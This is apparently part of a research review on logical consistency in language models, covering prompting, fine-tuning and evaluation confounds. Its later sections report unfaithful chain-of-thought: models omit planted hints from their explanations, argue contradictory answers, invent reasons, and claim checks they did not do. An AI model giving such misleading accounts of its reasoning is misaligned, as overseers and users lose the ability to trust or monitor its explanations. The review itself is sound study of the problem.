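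Switching on high reasoning, which draws on earlier training, helped GPT-5.4-mini far more, raising its family consistency to 85.4%. For GPT-5.4, the same setting left the total unchanged while greatly changing the results within it. This table gives the number of consistent families out of 50 in each area:

| Area | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 43 | 50 |
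| Syllogisms | 47 | 47 |
| De Morgan's laws | 50 | 50 |
| Quantifiers | 46 | 10 |
| Multi-step inference | 50 | 50 |
| Nested negation | 25 | 47 |
| Conditional fallacies | 42 | 49 |
| Total | 303 | 303 |

With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 was consistent on 36 more families across three areas but on 36 fewer in quantifiers. It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions and answered the other 131 correctly. Excluding the quantifier families, high reasoning raised its consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

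One possible cause is a difference between ordinary English and modern logic. In English, "all the guests are vegetarians" suggests that there are some guests. In modern logic the statement is true even if there are none, so it doesn't follow that some guests are vegetarians. A model that reasons at length might adopt the stricter reading. This is conjecture, and it would not explain why GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions but to 38 of the double negations. It gave different answers to two equivalent questions in at least 14 families.

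Gu and Chen conclude that the consistency gap reflects the models' capabilities rather than the prompting technique. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one step-by-step prompt. They also report only the total for that prompt, and GPT-5.4's results with high reasoning show that a total can stay the same while the results that make it up change a lot.

### Stating the rules of equivalence

A more specific prompt might explain the logic the model gets wrong. Liu and colleagues tried this in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. They generated problems in which the model is given facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. For example, the model is told that Aurora studies cinema, that anyone who studies cinema can appreciate film history, and that anyone who appreciates film history helps to preserve films. It must then decide whether Aurora helps to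 preserve films.

They then rewrote the rules without changing the facts or the question. One method replaces "if p, then q" with "not p, or q". The others add a double negation or apply De Morgan's laws. In the "mixed" version, each step of the problem gets a randomly chosen rewrite.

OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1–37.5% of problems between the original and mixed versions. For every model, this rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the rate of disagreement between repeated runs of the original. Accuracy fell by as much as 20 points.

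The rules in the expanded prompt covered De Morgan's laws and three other kinds of equivalence, each with a formula and advice on when to use it. Both this prompt and the ordinary one asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison shows what the rules added. On the mixed problems, Gemini's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy for this comparison, so it's unclear whether the models changed their answers less often, though these results make a large improvement unlikely.

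Liu and colleagues argue that the models fail to recognise equivalence, and that the rewritten problems are not simply harder. Their evidence is that answers changed in both directions between two kinds of rewrite. When they compared the mixed problems with the "not p, or q" versions, 12.5% of o3's answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. This is a good argument about those two versions, but it doesn't extend to the comparison with the original problems, where accuracy dropped because many more answers changed from right to wrong than the reverse.

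Some of the rewritten English is also ambiguous. A sentence that begins "It is not the case that" and continues with several alternatives joined by "or" can be read as denying all of them, including the conclusion. A model that reads it this way has misunderstood an awkward sentence, so a list of logical laws would not help it much.

### Similar accuracy, very different consistency

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems with ordinary "if–then" rules, then tested it on rewritten rules that it had not seen in training. They compared supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which rewarded only the correct final answer. They repeated each kind of training with their own method, LoGIST. These are the results on the mixed problems, in per cent:

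| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with LoGIST | Inconsistency rate | Inconsistency rate with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| PPO | 61.8 | 64.2 | 30.6 | 13.9 |
| GRPO | 62.7 | 66.8 | 37.1 | 16.6 |

Without LoGIST, the three models were about equally accurate, but the one trained with GRPO changed its answers almost twice as often as the supervised one. Perhaps training on the worked solutions produced a steadier procedure than rewarding final answers did. Liu and colleagues give no inconsistency rate for the original Llama, so it isn't clear whether any of this training made the model less consistent.

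LoGIST converts each problem into a decision diagram, a flowchart that branches on whether each basic statement is true and ends in "true" or "false". If the statements always come in the same order, logically equivalent rules produce the same diagram. A small network turns the diagram into a list of numbers, and extra attention layers pass them to the language model. The system adds 312 million weights to Llama. LoGIST reduced inconsistency on every kind of rewrite, including "not p, or q", where GRPO's rate fell from 38.1% to 19.9%.

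Liu and colleagues also wrote the diagram into the prompt as text, but this was not enough to make the supervised model use the logical structure. Its accuracy on the mixed problems barely changed, and its inconsistency rate rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. Both versions of a problem share the same diagram, so a model that relied on the diagram alone should rarely have changed its answer between them.

LoGIST requires a formal version of each problem, which ordinary users rarely have. When the original Llama translated the English text into formal versions, only 73.6% of them had the right structure. The GRPO model still reached 65.6% accuracy on the mixed problems with LoGIST, compared with 62.7% without it.

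### When a clear instruction is enough

Prompting did much better in one fact-checking test, but only with large models. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of facts from a database and asked whether a statement was correct given the list. They paired each true statement with a false one. For example, one statement named Hanoi as the capital of Vietnam, and the other named a village in Iran. A model was consistent on a pair if it accepted one statement and rejected the other.

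The improved prompt told the model to answer "yes" if the fact was in the list and "no" otherwise. The alternative was low-rank fine-tuning on 4,000 examples. These are the consistency scores on facts from the Freebase database, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Improved prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66 | 77 | 96 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76 | 64 | 94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81 | 79 | 86 |
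| Llama 2 70B | 53 | 99 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 98 | not tested |

The instruction helped the smallest model, hurt the next two and almost completely fixed Llama 2 70B. The ordinary prompt doesn't specify whether a fact missing from the list is false or the list might be incomplete. The improved prompt defines this, and the largest Llama model could apply the definition reliably, so its improvement came from clarifying the question.

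On these pairs, consistency is almost the same thing as accuracy. Every inconsistent pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so if a model never gets both facts in a pair wrong:

consistency = 2 × accuracy − 1

After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B was 97% accurate and 94% consistent, as the formula predicts. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model respects negation in ordinary sentences.

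Ghosh and colleagues tried two more prompts on Llama 2 7B. Adding two worked examples lowered its consistency from 76% to 58%. Adding two examples with a short explanation of each answer raised it to 86%. They suggest that logical consistency requires a change to the weights, because fine-tuning did better still, at 94%. But the prompt with explanations closed more than half of the gap, and Llama 2 70B needed no fine-tuning at all on this task. (The paper is also inconsistent about how the instruction alone affected Llama 2 7B, giving its score as 64% in one table and 79% in another.)

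Facts joined by "and" or "or" are a better test of logic. A model should accept "p and q" only if it accepts p and q separately. Fine-tuning raised average consistency across the three smaller models and all the datasets from 74% to 88%, although most of the test data came from databases the models had not trained on. Some scores fell. For example, Llama 2 7B's consistency on "or" questions from one of those databases dropped from 95% to 78%.

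Before fine-tuning, a model could be highly consistent but inaccurate. On one of De Morgan's laws, the original Llama 2 13B was 100% consistent but only 25% accurate because it labelled every statement true. After fine-tuning on data that included a few examples of these laws, it was 98% consistent and 99% accurate.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o was 81% consistent on facts of the form "p and (q or r)". Ghosh and colleagues tested the improved prompt only on single facts, so its success may not extend to compound ones.

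### Training on the rules themselves

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained models directly to satisfy logical rules. They call these models LoCo-LMs.

Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds:

loss = −log P(rule holds)

Let a be the probability that the model accepts p, and b the probability that it accepts q. As in ProbCT, "if p, then q" holds with probability 1 − a(1 − b). A model could raise this probability just by rejecting p, so Calanzone and colleagues add the known truth value of p. If p is true, q must be true as well, and the probability becomes a × b.

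Their full version also requires the model to treat each statement and its denial as opposites. Let a′ and b′ be the probabilities that it accepts "not p" and "not q". For a true p, the probability is then:

P = a × b × (1 − a′) × (1 − b′)

Suppose p is "an albatross is a bird" and q is "an albatross can fly", with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. If the model also accepts the denials of p and q with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, P is only 0.054. Training can raise P only by making the model more likely to accept the statements or less likely to accept their denials.

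Calanzone and colleagues used the *BeliefBank* data about animals and plants to compare this training with several prompts and with ordinary fine-tuning on true and false facts. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B, in per cent. The average covers six scores, including one for factual accuracy.

| Method | Consistent on negation | Consistent on implication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34 | 45 | 41 |
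| Worked examples in the prompt | 35 | 47 | 48 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 40 | 64 | 59 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 10 | 76 | 35 |
| Training on the negation rule | 48 | 14 | 46 |
| Training on the implication rule | 1 | 99 | 66 |
| Training on both rules | 82 | 76 | 80 |

The chain-of-thought prompt raised the average by 18 points without any training, mostly through gains on implications and factual accuracy. The prompt did little for negation. Worked examples were less reliable. They lowered the average of a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 52% to 47%, whereas training on both rules raised it to 78%.

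Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Llama 2 7B's average from 41% to 35% and its consistency on negation from 34% to 10%, which is direct evidence that fine-tuning on facts can make a model less consistent. The training data may partly explain the drop, since about 90% of the facts were false. In a related experiment, a smaller model trained on such data tended to label every statement false. A model with that tendency would label both a statement and its denial false but would rarely violate an implication, which matches the pattern in the table.

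Training a model to follow one logical rule may not make it follow another. The model trained only on implications almost never violated them, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its denial 99% of the time. Training on both implications and negation avoided this.

### Training on the majority answer

Both of these kinds of training require correct answers or known rules. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, used neither. They asked a model the same question in 4 to 15 wordings and, when more than half of the wordings produced the same answer, trained the model to give that answer to every wording. A second part of the loss brought the probabilities for wordings on which the model was less confident closer to those for wordings on which it was most confident.

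They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings get the same answer. If V is the number of wordings and n_c the number that get answer c:

agreement = Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (V(V − 1))

If seven of ten wordings get "yes" and three get "no", agreement is 53%. If nine get "yes", it is 80%.

Across 11 datasets, average agreement rose by 11.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and 14.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy, measured by F1, rose by 8.9 and 8.0 points. Nearly all of Qwen's gain in agreement came from training on the majority answer rather than from the second part of the loss. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairs.

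The method can also reinforce mistakes. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training made Qwen slightly more consistent, raising its agreement from 85% to 87%, but its F1 fell from 11.5% to 10% because the majority answer was often wrong.

Hejabi and colleagues did not compare their training with a better prompt, and they varied the wording of the instructions rather than the logical form of the question. But a user could apply the same idea without training by asking a question in several ways and taking the majority answer. Hejabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which voting across prompts gave the highest overall accuracy on 11 classification tasks.

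Voting might work well on logically equivalent questions too. Gu and Chen's figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini gave three or more wrong answers in at most 10 of the 350 families. A vote across all five versions, after reversing the answers to the negation flips where necessary, would therefore have given a single answer per family and been right in at least 97% of them. Gu and Chen didn't test this, and in practice someone would have to write the equivalent versions correctly, which a model that makes mistakes with contrapositives might not do reliably.

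### Asking first whether the conclusion is true

A prompt can also help when a model confuses whether a statement is true with whether it follows from the premises. If all pigs are birds and all birds have wings, it follows that all pigs have wings. Models are more likely to reject arguments like this than arguments of the same form about familiar facts.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Bonagiri (2025) tested a two-phase prompt called Self-Segregate. The first phase gives the model a statement from the argument, usually the conclusion, and asks whether the statement agrees with the model's knowledge. The second phase gives the whole argument and asks whether the conclusion follows. The comparison prompt already asked for written steps, so any gain was over chain-of-thought prompting.

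Across 11 models, average accuracy with the comparison prompt was 96% on syllogisms that agreed with common knowledge and 69% on those that conflicted with it. Self-Segregate reduced this gap from 27 points to 11 and raised overall accuracy by 7.5 points. If the two kinds of syllogism were equally common, accuracy on the conflicting syllogisms must have risen to about 84%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. For Qwen-2-72B, the gap fell from 47 points to 13.

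The prompt contains neither the answer nor any fact that leads to it, so the gain is good evidence that the models could already follow these arguments but often answered a different question, as expected if their task inference was skewed. The evidence would be stronger with a control that asked an unrelated question in the first phase, since any extra exchange might make a model answer more carefully.

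The benefit was smaller on other benchmarks. Accuracy improved little or not at all on FOLIO, which requires longer chains of deduction. Bonagiri also introduced CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 problems in nine forms of argument. Accuracy rose from 88% to 93% on familiar content and from 85% to 90% on conflicting content, so the three-point gap remained. This looks more like a general improvement in accuracy than a repair of a specific confusion.

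The thesis describes 27 points as the average drop across several datasets, but the figure appears to come from the syllogisms alone. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports an average drop of 14% across six datasets and renames the prompt Flag & Reason.

### The combination that is missing

These trials can't show how well a prompt repairs damage done by fine-tuning. The trial of written rules used Gemini, the fact-checking test used GPT-4o, and Gu and Chen also prompted commercial models. The fine-tuning data for all of these systems is undisclosed. Where researchers controlled the fine-tuning, they usually gave the better prompts only to the original model.

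A complete test would apply each prompt both before and after the same fine-tuning. Calanzone and colleagues came close with Llama 2 7B:

| | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41 | 59 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 35 | not reported |

If the missing score were near 59, the prompt would have fully made up for the loss from fine-tuning. If it were near 53, the prompt would have helped as much as before, by 18 points, but left the 6-point loss in place. If it stayed near 35, fine-tuning would have made the model unresponsive to the prompt, as it may have done to models trained only on short answers. Getting this score would take only one more run of the existing test, on a model that Calanzone and colleagues had already trained.

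## Telling robust reasoning from correct-looking answers

Reasoning is robust if its conclusion still holds after equivalent rewording, new content and the removal of hints. A higher score with a new prompt doesn't show that the reasoning is robust. A prompt that asks for reasoning may also raise accuracy by containing a hint, changing the form of the answer or giving the model more text to work with.

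### Other explanations for a gain

| What else could explain the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| The prompt supplied missing information | Give the same hint without asking for reasoning |
| The answer became easier to score | Score all answers by a method that accepts any wording, and have people check a sample |
| The model had more text or more attempts | Add meaningless text of the same length, and allow equal attempts under every prompt |
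| The experimenter chose the prompt on the test questions | Choose it on one set of questions and test it on another |
| The prompt triggered a template learned in training | Change the content, the number of steps and the logic, so that the right answer changes too |

A list of options is a hint in this sense, since it contains the right name. Extra attempts can help just as much. A model that is right 40% of the time will be right at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time, even if its reasoning doesn't change.

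Choosing a prompt by its score on the test questions inflates the reported accuracy, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an experimenter tries ten prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, and a paper that reports only that score will show a gain of about 8 points that doesn't exist. Prompts tested on the same questions tend to make the same mistakes, so the real bias is usually smaller.

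### When the scoring is at fault

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. A common way to score multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the written answers with the reference answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

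A prompt that adds "give only the letter" could therefore seem to repair a model that was already right. The opposite error is also possible, and may have occurred when Dai and colleagues marked answers wrong for lacking the label "Answer:".

Hua and colleagues' human study supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can hide such changes. The templates also didn't change the questions themselves, so the study can't show that failures on contrapositives or double negations are artefacts of evaluation.

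*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model used as a judge may be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions, and that researchers should measure this sensitivity rather than assume it is absent. Hua and colleagues compared two judges on ARC-Challenge and found very similar average scores, but the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 0.5 points with one judge and 2 points with the other.

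### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

The learned template is the hardest explanation to rule out, because nobody outside the company knows what a commercial model was trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. A model asked to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

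The models scored 100% on combinations they had trained on. These are the results on other combinations, in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1F1, F1F2, F2F1 | F2F2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| F1F2, F2F1, F2F2 | F1F1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| F1F2 only | F2F1 | 0 | 100 |
| F2F1 only | F1F2 | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the models wrote the right intermediate string and then a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues think the models copied the most similar routine from training. On F1F1, for example, a model might write NCCY correctly and then apply F2 instead of F1 again. In the last two rows, the models seem to have written the steps in the order from training, which was wrong for these tasks. The answers were still right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so scoring only the answers would have counted this as perfect reasoning.

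Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on two-step problems. Both reached 100% on problems of the same kind, but on a new combination Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. Both scored zero on one-step problems, even though every two-step answer they had learned to write began with a single step. This is good evidence that the models had learned a template. It also fits skewed task inference, since they could evidently carry out the first step but had learned to always add another.

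Departures from the training format also reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt. At a noise level of 5%, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for Llama and to 10% for Qwen. At 30%, it was about 1% or lower for both.

### Why "mirage" is too strong

Even a perfect reasoner would fail several of these tests. In one condition, the models were trained only on F1 and then had to use F2, which nothing in their training had explained. Noise hurt performance most when it changed the letters or the operations, and less when it changed the rest of the prompt. If noise replaces a letter in APPL, the information needed for the expected answer may be lost. The test of new combinations is fairer, but a model that has seen only three combinations of two operations has little reason to learn that operations can be combined freely.

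Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. Let B be the largest possible loss on one example, n the number of training examples, and Δ the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This is an upper bound on the error and does not show that the error is high. When the two distributions do not overlap, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound then gives no information about whether the model will fail.

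The models could generally handle the unseen combinations once these made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that strings of letters may not capture the richness of natural language. Their experiments show convincingly that fluent steps can come from a template, but not that they always do.

### Memorised puzzles and real generalisation

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, found both memorization and reasoning in the same models. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ana says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were a knight, Ana would be one too, but then her statement that he is a knave would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ana is a knight. If Ben instead says "at least one of us is a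 knave", the puzzle looks almost the same, but Ben is now the knight and Ana the knave.

A program generated puzzles with two to eight people, altered them in this way and worked out the new answers. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles of one size, and defined a memorisation score:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change)

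The models scored about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles, meaning they solved about half of them in the original form but not after a small change. This score needs a baseline, because a model that memorised nothing and reasoned correctly half the time would still score 25% (0.5 × 0.5). The better evidence of memorisation is that scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones.

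Changes to the logic reduced accuracy more than new names or a new order of statements. A test that only paraphrases its questions could therefore miss much of the memorisation. But one change of wording, stating that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

The same fine-tuning also taught the models something general. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Guessing would solve one in 256. Llama 3 8B even improved after training on answers that were all wrong somewhere, which it could not have done by memorising them. (Most of these answers still got some of the people right.)

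Prompting was much less effective. Xie and colleagues report that asking for steps, giving a worked example and taking a vote among several attempts made no fundamental difference to how models they had not fine-tuned did on hard puzzles. With a plain prompt, the best of these 2024 models solved 11% of the eight-person puzzles, while OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason, solved 86%.

### Contradictory answers, each with an argument

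Even when written steps raise accuracy, they may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to bias the models' answers, and the models' explanations did not mention the bias.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour without planting a bias. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is the Ajay River south of Salar de Arizaro?" and the same question with the places swapped. Exactly one question in each pair has the answer yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, often arguing that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. By that reasoning, the answer to the swapped question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts.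 In one of these, it argued that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other.

Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so these contradictions survived the most common remedy. The main test used ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. These are some of the rates:

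| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04 |

Models trained to reason had lower rates, but more reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose to 0.25% with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, partly because it made up reasons to answer questions it had previously declined.

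The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Early versions of the study reported rates of 3.2–19.6%, and better filtering of ambiguous questions cut these to 0.04–13.5%. A human check suggested that about 2% of the remaining pairs were still ambiguous, which is more than the whole rate for nine of the 16 models and settings tested but too little to explain GPT-4o-mini's 13%.

It is also unclear how many of these cases are rationalisations. In 52% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, such as the release date given for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model selects facts to suit its answer, but some of these pairs may be failures of recall, because rewording a question can change what a model recalls. The clearest cases of rationalisation are the 18% in which the model kept its facts and changed only its argument.

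Correct answers can come with bad arguments too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, correctly answered a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition by testing a single example for n = 2. It then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n ≥ 2.

### Answers settled before the steps

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. It cut the reasoning off after each sentence and checked whether the model would already give the answer it reached with the full reasoning. If it would, the later sentences probably didn't determine the answer.

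Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside five small models just before they began to write. They tried to predict the final answer from the hidden state with a simple classifier. Its score, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) | AUC before the steps |
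|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Judging whether sports statements are plausible | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

On tasks where written steps didn't help, the model's answer was largely determined before it wrote them. The answer was harder to predict on logical deduction, where steps helped most, and the AUC on that task was only 0.69–0.78 for the other four models. This suggests that written steps help determine the answer on at least some logic problems.

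Cox and colleagues then pushed the hidden states towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. This often changed the final answer, and the reasoning changed to match. In one example, a model that had correctly judged a sports statement wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. An experimenter can't rely on the reasoning steps to reveal this interference, because they may read as well as steps written without it.

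### The case for written explanations

Critics of the hint experiments argue that many explanations are incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention it. But many of these explanations still affected the answer. In some settings, replacing the written steps with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of these cases.

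Models were also more likely to mention some hints at least once when given more attempts. Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the right answers. Even with the professor hint, a user who reads only one explanation can't tell whether it leaves out the hint.

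Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question, which was whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Five other models predicted the answers of 18 models to slightly changed questions, with and without seeing the explanation of the original answer. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

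gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%. Gains were 11–37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. However, 5–15% of explanations misled all five predictors. For example, GPT-5.2 explained a choice in a traffic dilemma by a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the sexes of the pedestrians were swapped.

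Larger models may explain their own answers better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and found that each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in success. However, Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models.

Reasoning that looks careful is not a reliable sign either. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 15,282 pieces of reasoning by 15 open models. Expressions of doubt were three to seven times as common in models with trained reasoning, but in text-only models, answers accompanied by doubt were 14 points less accurate. One of the strongest signs of a correct answer was confidence that matched the quality of the argument, though that label may be partly circular because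 the labeling model had seen the right answers.

Comparing these measures before and after fine-tuning would show whether the training made a model's explanations less faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends this comparison for training after the initial stage and reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

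### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of contrapositive questions correctly. A new prompt states the rule that "if p, then q" also means "if not q, then not p", and tells the model to reason step by step. Accuracy rises to 80%. A control prompt states the same rule but doesn't ask for reasoning, and accuracy reaches 75%.

The reminder alone accounts for 35 of the 40 points, leaving 5 for the request to reason. Some of those 5 may come from the extra text. For example, if the reminder followed by meaningless filler reached 78%, only 2 points would remain for the request to reason.

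This doesn't mean that reasoning is worth only 5 points in general. Suppose a request for steps without the reminder would reach 60%:

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| No request for steps | 40 | 75 |
| Request for steps | 60 | 80 |

Reasoning now adds 20 points on its own but only 5 when the prompt already includes the reminder. The two effects overlap, perhaps because the model can sometimes work out the rule for itself. To detect this overlap, an experiment must test the model with neither reasoning nor the reminder, with each alone, and with both.

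A 5-point difference is also easy to get by chance. Suppose that, on 100 questions, asking for steps corrects eight answers and spoils three. If asking for steps had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The experiment would need about 340 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

A prompt that raises accuracy could make the model less consistent. If the model scored 40% on both the original questions and equivalent rewordings, it might have given matching answers to every pair. If the new prompt raises the score on the original questions to 80% and leaves the score on the rewordings at 40%, the model must give different answers to at least 40% of the pairs.

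### The minimum for a claim of repair

To claim that a prompt repaired a fine-tuned model, researchers need to test the same model before and after fine-tuning on known data, with both the plain prompt and the new one. They must finalize the new prompt before the test and use facts or questions that they didn't draw on to write it. Each question needs several logically equivalent versions and at least one altered version with a different answer. Researchers must also keep the scoring and the number of attempts the same throughout, and repeat the runs to measure noise. They should report how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, as well as the average score.

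A company that only wants consistent answers needs no further tests, since a hint that works on new questions is useful whatever the reason. Anyone who credits the improvement to reasoning also needs to test the hint alone, the request for steps alone, and a filler control. They should check both the steps and the answers, because the models trained on F1 and F2 could get either one right without the other.
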